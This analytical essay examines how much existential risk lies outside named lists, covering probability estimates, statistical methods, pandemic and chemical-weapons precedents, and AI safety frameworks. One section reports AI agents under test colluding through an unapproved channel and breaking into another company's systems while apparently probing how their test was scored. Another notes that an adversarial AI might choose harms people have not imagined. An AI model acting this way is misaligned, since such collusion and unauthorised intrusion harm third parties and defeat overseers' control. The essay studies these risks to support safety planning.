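Ord's row for unforeseen risks accounts for 3.33 of the 18.99 percentage points in his sum, or 17.6%, so the dangers he could name cover about 82%. The sum is slightly higher than the total of 1 in 6 (16.7%) he gave Wiblin and colleagues because adding the rows counts a century with two catastrophes twice, and presumably also because Ord rounded the total.

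Pamlin and Armstrong put the probability of unknown consequences at 0.1%, and their seven named dangers other than AI add up to only 0.03026%. If AI's probability is 0, unknown consequences make up 77% of the total risk (0.1 ÷ 0.13026). If it is 10%, they make up 1% (0.1 ÷ 10.13026). The named dangers could therefore cover 23% or 99% of the risk, depending on the figure for AI. Safeguards that halved every named danger would remove about 12% of all risk in the first case and nearly 50% in the second.

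The unforeseen share of the risk in Ord's estimates also depends heavily on his figure for AI. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his 10% for AI combines a chance of about 50% that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century with a chance of about 20% that they would then lose control of their future. Someone who accepts Ord's other numbers, including his estimate of unforeseen risk, but thinks such a system is almost certain to arrive would put AI at 20% and the unforeseen share at 11.5%. If they instead thought AI poses no existential risk, the unforeseen share would be 37%.

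The 2015 figures are especially unreliable. Pamlin and Armstrong called them "placeholder estimates", which they hoped to improve with expert surveys, fault trees and simulations. If the three dangers without figures together added another 0.1% of risk, the 77% would fall to 43%. Published copies also give different figures for climate change, either 0.005% or 0.01%, though the higher one would lower the 77% only to 74%. When the report came out, Armstrong said it would be wildly overconfident to put the risk of extinction below 5%. If the total were 5% and the figure for unknown consequences stayed the same, they would make up only 2% of the total.

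The two unforeseen categories don't contain the same things, either. An article on Broadly, a website run by Vice, described some examples from the 2015 report: a video game so addictive that people die rather than stop playing, animals that experimenters have made more intelligent than humans, and deadly aliens. Pamlin and Armstrong argued that many risks of this kind could add up to a significant share of the danger even if each looked extremely unlikely. They also pointed out that many of today's risks would once have sounded ridiculous. But people have already thought of these examples, so the 0.1% is only partly an estimate of unknown unknowns.

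According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Ord's "other" human-made dangers include aliens, dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes from other planets and radical scientific experiments. These need quite different safeguards. If we treat that row as too broad to count as part of the list, the share of risk outside the list rises from 18% to 28%.

Some foreseen dangers may be missing from both the named and the unforeseen rows. One question in the same forum post is what Ord's AI row includes. He mainly discusses a system that seizes control, but he also mentions a gradual transfer of power to machines and the deliberate misuse of powerful systems. If the 10% covers only a seizure of control, the table omits the probability of the other two, even though Ord foresaw both.

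Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If only the unforeseen row were wrong by that much, its share could range from 7% to 39%. If all the other rows were also wrong by that much in the opposite direction, the range would be 2% to 66%. The forum post said that even a factor of three sounded surprisingly precise for this subject. A commenter added that nobody can check whether Ord's probabilities are well calibrated, because the events are too few and too far in the future. People could test his forecasts of other events, but would have to hope that his skill carried over.

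Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that his 1 in 6 estimate assumes humanity will make a serious effort to reduce the risk, and that the figure would be about 1 in 3 if people mostly kept ignoring it. He expects near misses and other visible signs of danger from AI and biotechnology to prompt this effort. If the effort reduced only the named risks, unforeseen risks would make up 10% of the total risk without it and 20% with it.

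The two estimates would be more informative if they came from separate lines of research. Ord and Armstrong worked at the same Oxford institute, and the 2015 report acknowledges Ord's contribution, yet their figures for unforeseen risks differ by a factor of 33. Neither figure comes from a calculation that someone else could repeat. Dickens's extrapolation from recently recognised dangers suggests that unforeseen risks could be large, but it gives no number. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of possible causes, points to the basic difficulty that extinction would require events that have been very improbable in the past or have no precedent.

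One could also estimate the total risk without listing any dangers, then subtract the risk from the named ones. A commenter on Dickens's essay notes that writers on the "doomsday argument" have in effect attempted the first step. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott assumed that a person is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order of all human births. On that assumption, if n people have lived so far, the chance that humanity ends within the next m births is m/(n + m). If 120 billion people have lived so far and 13 billion more would be born over the next century, the chance of extinction in that time is 13/133, or about 10%.

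Ord's named dangers add up to 15.7%, so subtracting them from the total would leave a negative number for the unlisted ones. The comparison is imperfect because Ord's figure includes catastrophes that leave people alive. But subtraction would be unreliable even if both figures measured the same thing, since a small error in either could eliminate the remainder or double it. Gott's assumption is also highly controversial, and another participant in the discussion called reasoning of this kind "pretty suspect".

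### What long survival can rule out

Ord's table has no row for unforeseen natural dangers, and it doesn't need one because his argument from 2,000 centuries of human survival already covers them. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) gives the detailed calculation.

They assume that nature gives humanity a constant extinction rate, μ, per year. The chance of surviving for t years is then

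P(survival) = e^(−μt).

If *Homo sapiens* has existed for 200,000 years, its chance of surviving that long was one in ten at a natural extinction rate of about 1 in 87,000 per year, and one in a million at about 1 in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the true rate is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Counting the 2 million years since the genus *Homo* appeared lowers the 1 in 87,000 limit to 1 in 870,000.

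An annual risk of 1 in 87,000 comes to about 1 in 870 over a century. Ord's rows for asteroids, supervolcanoes and stellar explosions already account for about 1 in 10,000. Unlisted natural dangers are therefore unlikely to add more than about 0.1 of a percentage point to his total of 19 percent, and the longer record of the genus would make that limit far lower.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also examined the objection that only survivors can look back. Suppose natural disasters usually wiped out a species like ours within 1,000 years, and such a species took a million years on average to become able to study its own past, though this could happen by chance at any time. Almost every such species would die out first. The few exceptions would have developed the ability early, typically after about 1,000 years, so they would find a very short history behind them. Our history is at least 200,000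 years long, which is evidence against such a high extinction rate. In this model, survivorship bias raises the limit on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two, however slowly the ability tends to develop.

The bias could be severe if developing the ability always took almost exactly 200,000 years. Every species that developed it would then have a long history, however much danger it had faced. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible because biological and cultural change nearly always involves chance. They also find that their limits are consistent with the extinction rates of other mammals and the lifespans of other human species. This answers Bostrom's warning well for natural dangers.

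The calculation constrains the risk from new technology much less. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. If the annual risk of extinction were 2.8%, or 94% over a century, they would still have had a one-in-ten chance of surviving that long. Survival since 1945 therefore rules out almost none of the rates of interest. For a technology that nobody has invented, the exposure time is zero, so the probability of having survived it is 1 whatever the rate, and every rate fits the record equally well. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say they can offer no similar guarantee for dangers our ancestors did not face.

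The limit is also less reliable for natural diseases that aircraft can spread around the world in days, although medicine has improved too. It excludes catastrophes that some people survive.

### Estimating new kinds of event from a record

People with a record of past events can estimate the chance of something new without imagining what it would be. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Biologists can use it to estimate what fraction of the animals in a forest belong to species they have not yet caught.

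Suppose that a safety inspector has a record of 40 accidents, and that six kinds of accident appear in it exactly once. The inspector picks one of the 40 at random, sets it aside, and asks whether the other 39 include an accident of the same kind. They don't if it is one of the six that occurred only once, which has a chance of 6/40, or 15%. The next accident will stand in almost the same relation to the 40 already on record. This gives the Good–Turing estimate:

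P(next event is of a new kind) ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all events seen.

The inspector can use this method without a list of possible accidents. But it assumes that accidents are independent and that the next one comes from the same mix as those on record. If the factory replaces half its machines with robots, the inspector can't use the old record to estimate how often the robots will fail in new ways. The estimate is also rough when the record is short, since each kind of accident that happened only once adds 2.5 percentage points.

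The estimate also depends on how the inspector sorts accidents into kinds. It is 100% if the descriptions are detailed enough to make all 40 accidents unique, and 0 if the inspector calls them all "equipment failure". Someone using the method to choose safeguards should therefore group accidents that the same safeguard would prevent. Even then, the method counts accidents without weighting them by harm. Accidents of new kinds might make up 15% of the total but cause most of the deaths, because nobody has prepared for them.

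No existential catastrophe has occurred, so the method gives 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. After one, the estimate would be 1 ÷ 1, or 100%, but nobody would be able to use it.

Researchers could apply the method to near misses, such as nuclear false alarms and laboratory leaks, if they assumed that near misses come from the same mixture of dangers as catastrophes. Suppose again that they find 40 near misses, six of which are the only one of their kind. Then 6/40, or 15%, of future near misses should be of a new kind. If new and familiar kinds are equally likely to turn into catastrophes, new kinds also account for 15% of catastrophes. If new kinds are ten times as likely to turn into catastrophes, because no safeguards against them exist, they account for 1.5/(1.5 + 0.85), or 64%. If they are only a tenth as likely, they account for 2%.

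The researchers would also have to assume that people notice unfamiliar near misses as reliably as familiar ones, which is doubtful. Officers watch for false missile warnings and report them, whereas someone who narrowly avoids an unknown kind of disaster may never realise it. That would make the estimate too low. Some of the worst dangers may also produce no near misses before a new technology arrives.

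### Why it matters how many dangers are missing

Even with a reliable estimate of q, planners would not know whether more research could reduce it substantially, because the same total could come from a handful of unlisted dangers or from thousands. If the dangers are equally likely, finding and fixing five of them halves the unlisted risk when there are ten, but reduces it by only 0.05% when there are 10,000.

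Koopman (2018), an engineer who studies the safety of self-driving cars, made the same point with an example in slides for a NASA workshop. In the example, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles, so they see about 1,000 surprises. If there are 100 equally common kinds of surprise, they see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurs only once in 100 billion miles. The developers see about 1% of the kinds, and fixing all of those increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million.

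The developers could use the Good–Turing estimate to tell which situation they were in, but only because they had survived the first 1,000 surprises. With 100 kinds, almost none would appear exactly once, so the estimate would be close to 0. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 would appear exactly once, and the developers would correctly estimate that 99% of future surprises would be new.

Koopman doubted that developers could make self-driving cars safe just by driving them, waiting for failures and fixing each one. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warned that a "heavy tail", meaning many rare surprises that together make up much of the danger, could make this method unworkable. He thought it would help to generalise from situations cars had met on the road to whole classes of unusual situation, but that cars would also need to cope with situations nobody had foreseen.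 His later article *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* called remote human assistance the "unlikely hero", provided that companies take its effectiveness seriously. Remote assistance is a general capacity, since one person can help with many problems that engineers did not anticipate. But the car must first recognise that it needs help, and the helper must have time to give it.

*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum post, argues that we should expect many rare problems in complicated settings because each new condition multiplies the number of possible combinations. Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent produce more than a million combinations, and fixing the problem that one combination causes may not help with the others. Civilisation involves far more than 20 conditions. However, only a minority of combinations of driving conditions cause problems, and a far smaller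 proportion of civilisation's combinations could permanently end humanity's prospects.

The risk from named dangers is quite concentrated, at least on Ord's figures, because AI and engineered pandemics make up 70% of his sum. The unforeseen risk might also be concentrated, with most of it in one or two technologies that nobody has invented, or it might be spread thinly if people have already found the most likely dangers. Car testers tend to find the common problems first, but researchers won't necessarily find existential risks in order of probability, because they can't identify a danger from a future technology before somebody has at least thought of that technology.

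Koopman's numbers also rest on the assumption that each fix works against only one kind of surprise. That is roughly true of a targeted safeguard such as the ban on building mirror bacteria, but not of a food plan that works after several different disasters. The number of dangers missing from the list therefore matters less to planners who block the routes to harm that several dangers share.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

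Researchers can also try to imagine dangers that no one has thought of yet. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this for advanced AI by combining detailed disaster stories with methods from insurance. It aims to counter what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst that has already happened.

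Carpenter and colleagues want permanent teams to produce scenarios for AI in a process modelled on an exercise that the American government runs for terrorism insurance. In one of that exercise's scenarios, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT spreads radioactive caesium-137 over Atlanta at 11am on a particular Tuesday. Insurers estimate how much they would have to pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers, although no such attack has happened. For AI, one team would write a scenario, and a separate group of underwriters, the people who price insurance, would estimate its probability and cost. An agency would publish the results and commission the next scenario.

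They divide possible catastrophes into three classes: ones nobody has imagined, ones that people have imagined but not observed, and ones that have already happened. Writing a new story moves a catastrophe from the first class to the second. They assume nobody forgets an imagined catastrophe, so the first class shrinks with each new story unless new dangers arise.

Each kind of catastrophe has an average rate, λ, and an average loss, ξ. If a disaster has happened N times in T years, the analyst estimates λ as N/T and ξ as the average of the N losses. For an imagined disaster, the underwriters supply both numbers. Ignoring slow, continuous losses, as the process does, the estimate of total risk is

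expected loss per year = Σ λξ for observed disasters + Σ λξ for imagined disasters.

Carpenter and colleagues call this the "process-knowable risk estimate". They compare it with the estimate of an analyst who does not speculate systematically but still picks up a fraction π of the imagined risk. This analyst's estimate is lower than theirs by (1 − π)λξ for each imagined disaster. Suppose a disaster would happen once in 1,000 years and cost $200 billion, an average of $200 million a year. An analyst with π = 0.25 would miss $150 million of that and would also underestimate how much losses could vary from year to year.

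In the model, speculation helps most at the beginning, before other analysts have had time to notice the same dangers, and where they would notice few of them anyway. The agency should pay for another round as long as the expected benefit, including finding ways to prevent or limit the disaster, exceeds the cost of writing and pricing the story. If each story teaches people about a whole class of dangers, the returns should eventually fall, but if new kinds keep appearing, it might be worth continuing indefinitely.

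These results are less impressive than they look because Carpenter and colleagues measure the ordinary analyst's shortfall against their own estimate. An analyst who leaves out part of the imagined risk will almost automatically get a lower total. Whether the higher total is closer to the truth depends on how accurate the underwriters are. Suppose the true average loss from imagined disasters is $100 million a year but the underwriters say $200 million. An analyst who counts only half of the underwriters' figure would get the correct amount. Carpenter and colleagues claim that even biased speculation is better than none as long as it produces new scenarios, but this example shows that it can make the estimate worse. They offer no data on whether it does in practice.

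They acknowledge that when underwriters are too anxious, an analyst who ignored the story might avoid a false alarm. They propose keeping the storytellers and the underwriters apart, so that the underwriters can treat a frightening story sceptically. This is sensible, since someone who has spent weeks making a disaster seem plausible is badly placed to judge its probability. But part of the argument assumes that the underwriters' errors shrink as the imagined disaster gets larger. That seems doubtful for existential risks, because underwriters have no experience of anything similar.

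The detail in the stories also makes the risk harder to estimate. An attack on Atlanta at a stated minute on a stated day has almost no chance of happening exactly as described. To estimate the risk from radioactive bombs, we have to add up the probabilities of many similar attacks in other cities and at other times, without counting any twice. Detail is useful for estimating costs and finding places to intervene, but people often judge a detailed story more probable than a vague one, even though adding detail can never make it more likely.

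The formula also works only if every average loss is finite. Pamlin and Armstrong described their twelve risks as having potentially infinite impact, and a single infinite loss would make the sum infinite. Carpenter and colleagues warn against letting one horrific story determine policy like this. For existential risks, an agency could avoid the problem by adding up only the probabilities, but it would have to get them from people who have never seen such an event.

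The basic model also assumes that disasters arrive independently, so one doesn't make the next more likely. Carpenter and colleagues accept that real disasters may cluster, for example when many attackers exploit a newly discovered weakness, and that damage to a power grid could spread to financial markets. They think the method could be adapted to this. They also warn that an AI system working against people might learn which harms people have imagined and choose a different one. Publishing the scenarios would then shift some of the danger from listed harms to unlisted ones, so they suggest keeping part of the work secret, although this would make it harder to share and combine ideas.

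The estimate's biggest limitation here is that it leaves out the unimagined class altogether. The process may shrink q, but it can't show how much is left. Carpenter and colleagues note that people who speculate might become overconfident and underestimate what they have still not imagined. The students and mechanics gave too little weight to missing branches of a fault tree, which suggests that this could happen.

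Comparing lists made by separate teams could give a rough idea of how many scenarios are still missing. Suppose one team lists 40 scenarios, another lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so we might guess that it found half of all scenarios. That would make 60 in total, and the teams have found 50 between them, so 10 would be missing. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

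The guess of ten missing scenarios would not show how likely they are. It would also be too low if the teams had read the same books, or if some dangers were hard for both to imagine. Two panels of scientists in 1930 could have produced identical lists, which would have implied that nothing was missing, even though neither list would have included nuclear weapons.

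## How safety plans and rules deal with dangers they did not name

Governments and companies build plans, treaties and safety policies around lists of dangers, but sometimes they face a danger they did not prepare for. Humanity could recover from Covid-19, the Novichok poisonings and the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, so people could see afterwards which preparations had helped. These cases are some of the best evidence on how lists and general capacity work in practice.

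### Britain's plan for influenza

From 2005 until Covid-19, British officials rated pandemic influenza the most serious civil emergency facing the country. In *Module 1 report*, the first report of the public inquiry into the pandemic, Hallett (2024) concluded that they had prepared for the wrong disease. Their risk assessments did include new infectious diseases other than influenza, but in 2019 the worst case they thought it reasonable to plan for was 200 deaths from such a disease, compared with 820,000 from influenza. By June 2023 the UK had recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving Covid-19, over a thousand times the worst case for a new disease.

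Officials based the smaller scenario entirely on SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003, and assumed that basic contact tracing would contain anything similar. Their expert advisers had called such an outbreak probable and said they could not yet estimate its likelihood or impact any further, but the planners ended up with a low estimate.

Covid-19 was therefore more an underrated danger than a missing one. Several government departments told the inquiry that it was a "black swan", an event nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Hallett rejected this because SARS and MERS, both caused by coronaviruses, had already shown that a coronavirus pandemic was possible. One of her expert witnesses said such a pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020. This is easier to say in hindsight, and the same witness thought it unreasonable to expect the UK to have been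 fully prepared for an unknown pathogen on this scale. Hallett agreed but still thought officials should have assessed the risk.

Besides planning for the wrong disease, the government's only pandemic strategy, written in 2011, assumed that nobody could stop a pandemic virus from spreading. It was mainly a plan for coping with as many as 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the inquiry that assuming the spread could not be stopped was a bigger error than planning for influenza. He had an obvious reason to blame a strategy he had inherited, but his predecessor agreed, and England's chief medical officer said he "half" agreed. A severe influenza pandemic would have exposed the same weakness, so planning for more diseases would not have been enough alone to fix it.

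Planners had meant the strategy to be flexible enough for other diseases, and the thinking at the time was "ready for flu, ready for anything". But when Covid-19 arrived, ministers virtually abandoned it and improvised a lockdown. A plan's adaptability is uncertain until someone has tried to adapt it.

### The capacities that were missing and those that helped

The most damaging gap was the lack of a system that officials could expand quickly to test people, trace their contacts and isolate them. England had a programme for dangerous infectious diseases, but its four specialist centres for airborne diseases had two beds each. In February 2016 officials rehearsed a MERS outbreak with 50 confirmed cases. They asked for a briefing on South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during its 2015 outbreak, and for a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department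 never completed either.

South Korea expanded its laboratories and isolation facilities after MERS, and Taiwan had learned similar lessons from SARS. Both could test people and isolate cases soon after Covid-19 appeared. Each had prepared for the return of a particular coronavirus, and Covid-19 was caused by a close relative. Their experience is often cited as a success for general preparedness, but it supports targeted preparation with some margin at least as well.

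Other shortages were less specific to coronaviruses. Frontline workers lacked adequate protective equipment and the government wasted billions, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Failures and systemic flaws left frontline workers without adequate PPE* (2026). Statisticians had to create a national infection survey from scratch. Between 2009 and January 2020, the government committed only about £3.8 million to nine "hibernated" studies, which researchers design in advance and start when an outbreak begins.

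Hallett's *Module 4 Chair's Statement* notes that developing and approving a vaccine can take 10 to 20 years, but the public began to receive an effective Covid-19 vaccine within a year of the UK's first case. According to one study reported by Boad (2026) in *Covid-19 vaccine rollout a “success story”*, the speed of vaccination saved nearly half a million lives. Starmer (2026), responding to the inquiry as prime minister, attributed this success to the country's life sciences sector, its universal health services and the dedication of their staff, none of which existed to deal with Covid-19.

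But the vaccine makers also had a head start from earlier work on coronaviruses. Oxford researchers had already tested a MERS vaccine that used the same carrier virus as their later Covid-19 vaccine, and in 2017 American researchers had published a way to stabilise the coronavirus protein that most of the vaccines used. The first drug shown to save lives, dexamethasone, owed much less to such work. It is a cheap steroid that doctors had prescribed for decades, and a large British trial found in June 2020 that it cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

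Money was another general capacity the government drew on, and its Covid-19 spending is expected to exceed £376 billion. George Osborne, the chancellor from 2010 to 2016, argued that the country could borrow so much only because he had first repaired the public finances. Two experts on health inequality told the inquiry that Britain had entered the pandemic with depleted public services and worsening health among its poorest people. Sound finances and spare hospital beds both help in almost any disaster, but a government may have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

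General capacity is also hard to measure before it is needed. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the UK second out of 195 countries for preparedness. Hallett remarks that the country was prepared only to carry out the 2011 strategy.

She recommended that officials plan for a wider range of scenarios, and for preventing emergencies as well as coping with them. The official who ran the risk assessments before the pandemic had objected that her staff lacked the capacity to study many scenarios. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023, told the inquiry that nobody can have a specific response ready for every eventuality, but that some "generic capabilities" are useful in nearly all of them. Planners can reconcile these positions by using a few very different scenarios to find out which capabilities they keep needing. The UK government has since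 strengthened outside challenge to its risk assessments and designed a national programme of exercises.

### Disease X and pathogen families

The World Health Organization (WHO) had a better list than the UK. In 2017 its experts named SARS and MERS among the diseases that most urgently needed research. They left out influenza because vaccines for it already existed. In 2018 they added "Disease X", which stood for a pandemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to infect people. Covid-19 was arguably both a Disease X and a close relative of SARS and MERS.

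Disease X is a catch-all category, so nobody can make a vaccine against it. But it was more useful than Bostrom's "something unforeseen" because it applied only to infectious disease and there was a research budget it could influence. Anyone who takes it seriously has a reason to pay for vaccine methods that can be adapted quickly, laboratories that can identify an unfamiliar virus, and factories that can switch products.

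Scientists estimate that mammals and birds carry about 750,000 undiscovered viruses that could infect people, which is too many to list one by one. In 2024 the WHO published a different approach, based on an assessment by more than 200 scientists of 28 families of viruses and a core group of bacteria, covering 1,652 pathogens in all. It recommends that researchers study a "prototype" from each important family, a representative member that should help them learn how to make vaccines and drugs against its relatives. This gives researchers a much shorter list that is still specific enough to use.

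The prototype method depends on a new pathogen resembling a known one. The coronavirus vaccines are a good precedent, but a prototype is less helpful if related pathogens differ in the feature that a vaccine targets. Developers have tried for four decades to make an effective HIV vaccine and failed, although they know the virus's family well. The method would not cover mirror bacteria at all, because their reversed molecules would matter more than the species they were modelled on.

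Hallett also lists the traits that make a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic: it adapts and spreads easily, and people pass it on before they have symptoms or without ever having any. Planning around these traits is closer to the third view, since clean indoor air and good respirators would help against an airborne pathogen from any family.

### Named chemicals and a general ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a list with a general rule. The list consists of three schedules of chemicals and chemical families. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents such as sarin and VX, which have little or no peaceful use. Under the general rule, known as the general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical, listed or not, is a chemical weapon unless it is meant for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and its type and quantity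 are consistent with that purpose.

Chlorine shows why the Chemical Weapons Convention needs both a list of controlled chemicals and a general ban on using toxic chemicals as weapons. Chlorine is not on the list because water companies and factories use enormous amounts of it. But armies used it as a weapon in the First World War, and in 2016 international investigators concluded that Syrian government forces had dropped it on the town of Talmenes in 2014. The general ban covers such attacks while leaving chlorine's ordinary uses legal.

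The Novichok agents are nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret from the 1970s. In March 2018, somebody used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The Skripals survived, but Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died that July after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. No Novichok was on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules at the time, but the attack was still illegal under the convention's general ban on using toxic chemicals as weapons.

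General medical and laboratory capacity helped the victims. All nerve agents disable the same enzyme, so doctors could use the drugs and intensive care they would have used for sarin. Britain's military research laboratory at Porton Down, a few miles away, identified the poison. The treatment is a small example of blocking a shared route, since it worked against a chemical hospital staff had probably never expected to see.

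The Novichoks were already a known danger. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, helped to expose it in 1992 and published chemical structures in a book in 2008. In 2009 the United States told its diplomats not to bring up the book, according to a leaked cable. Scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, said in a report for its 2013 review that they had too little information to comment on whether the agents existed. Officials had a plausible reason for silence, since adding a chemical to the public schedules would also show would-be poisoners that it works. A danger can therefore stay off a list because people who know about it prefer not to publish it.

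In November 2019 the treaty's members added the Novichoks to Schedule 1, the first time they had changed the schedules. Since June 2020 governments have had to declare any production of the listed agents, admit inspectors to the facilities and observe strict limits on quantities and transfers. The general rule does not require routine inspections like these, because inspectors could not check the purpose of every toxic chemical. Any member can demand a special inspection of a suspicious site, but none did in the treaty's first quarter-century.

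The new entries covered whole families of chemicals, but not every similar nerve agent. In August 2020, two months after the entries took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight from Siberia. The OPCW found a nerve agent in his blood that was structurally similar to two of the new entries but was not on the schedules, so again only the general rule covered it.

People can disagree about what a general rule covers. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and in 2002 Russian forces pumped a sedative gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, killing more than 120 hostages. The treaty's members did not decide until 2021 that spraying such chemicals is not a legitimate police method.

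The general rule depends on intent, which is a larger limitation for irrecoverable risks. It covers a poison that nobody has invented yet, but only if someone means to use it as a weapon. A rule of this kind would not stop a laboratory from building mirror bacteria in the hope of making better medicines, because that purpose is peaceful. The schedules have less of this weakness because their limits on production apply whatever the chemist intends. For accidents, it may be better to define the general category by what a thing could do than by what its makers intend.

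### Named categories in AI safety frameworks

Developers of advanced AI publish frameworks that list dangerous capabilities, set thresholds for them and promise safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. These frameworks resemble the chemical schedules much more than the general ban. Chin reports that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agree on three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber threats, and advanced autonomous behaviour.

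OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, named four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. In a clause headed "unknown unknowns", OpenAI wrote that the list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep looking for new categories of catastrophic risk. The clause made somebody responsible for looking, but it had no threshold, test or deadline, so an outsider would have found it hard to tell whether the company was keeping the promise.

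OpenAI dropped the clause when it revised the framework in April 2025. The new version has three "tracked" categories: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Five "research" categories cover dangers that might become serious but do not yet qualify for tracking, including long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards. The company still describes a broad process for assessing risks and may use it to add categories.

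OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. The company must be able to identify a plausible path to the harm and measure the relevant capability. The harm must also be severe, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These are sensible tests for deciding where to put expensive safeguards, and the last one comes close to the idea of irrecoverable loss. But an unknown unknown always fails the first test, because nobody can identify a path to a harm they haven't thought of. Gradual disempowerment might fail the second, because the relevant capabilities may be hard to measure.

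The categories also depend on who writes the list. OpenAI removed persuasion in the 2025 revision, leaving it to other company policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. The two companies presumably had much the same evidence, so they seem to disagree about which known dangers belong on the list, and thinking of more dangers would not settle that.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is closer to the chemical treaty. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must always assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also follow a structured process to identify other systemic risks, starting from broad headings such as public health, public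 security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its testing provisions include open-ended tests meant to reveal unexpected behaviour.

The chemical ban covers poisons that nobody has thought of yet, but under this second part a company must usually identify an unnamed AI risk before it has to do anything about it. A company that searches carelessly will therefore have fewer duties. The code's rules on serious incidents avoid this problem because they depend on the harm. If a model contributes to a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, its developer must report it within a fixed number of days, however it happened. This works for unnamed dangers only if they cause smaller harms before an irrecoverable one.

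Yu and colleagues suggest another way to find missing entries. The makers of safety tests could accept newly discovered failures from outsiders and credit the people who find them. This would have helped at Three Mile Island, where an engineer's warning never reached the operators.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a short independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

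The intrusion fell within broad categories of risk that were already listed. Cybersecurity was a tracked category in OpenAI's framework, and the agents were taking a cybersecurity test at the time. In the European code, the intrusion fits cyber offence and at least partly fits loss of control. The code also lists collusion between AI systems as a possible source of risk.

At the level of detail that safeguards require, the answer is closer to no. The cybersecurity category mostly covers how much damage a model could do, and much of the concern is that a criminal or hostile government would use the model. In this case, nobody had asked for the attack. The "research" categories of long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards fit it better, but OpenAI had not set thresholds for them. The harm also came from the testing, which was supposed to measure the danger safely. As with Covid-19, people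 had named the general danger but prepared for a different version of it.

Ordinary disclosure helped, because a company can detect and report a break-in without knowing who or what is behind it. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI then contained the agents, and in August it announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Axios reported that OpenAI would also rewrite its safety rules.

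The attack did far less damage than OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, so it is a useful precursor. That threshold is thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. The revised rules will presumably cover groups of agents much better. But the attack is weak evidence about dangers that no category would have covered, and it can't show that detection after the fact would be fast enough against more capable systems.

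### A simple rule for dividing effort

If a targeted programme and a general one cost the same, a simple rule shows which does more good. Let *a* be the fraction by which the targeted programme cuts every listed risk, *b* the fraction by which the general one cuts all risk, and *c* the list's coverage. The general programme is better when

*b* > *a* × *c*.

Of the two published sets of estimates in the previous section, Ord's gives a *c* of 0.82, and Pamlin and Armstrong's gives 0.23 when the risk from AI is zero. The table shows how effective general capacity would have to be in each case.

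| Cut in listed risk from the targeted programme (*a*) | General capacity is better above this *b* if *c* = 0.82 | If *c* = 0.23 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.4% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 41% | 11.5% |
| 90% | 73.8% | 20.7% |

If the targeted programme halves listed risk and the general one cuts all risk by a fifth, the targeted programme reduces total risk about twice as much on Ord's figures (41% against 20%). On the other figures, the general programme reduces it nearly twice as much (20% against 11.5%).

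Someone who thinks the two estimates equally likely to be correct should pool their risks rather than average their coverage. Total risk is about 19% in Ord's table and about 0.13% in the other, so most of the risk that either programme could remove exists only if Ord is roughly right. Adding the listed risk in both, 15.66 and 0.03 percentage points, and dividing by the combined total of 19.12 still gives a coverage of 0.82. An estimate with low coverage should change the decision only if its total risk is substantial or the person is very confident in that estimate.

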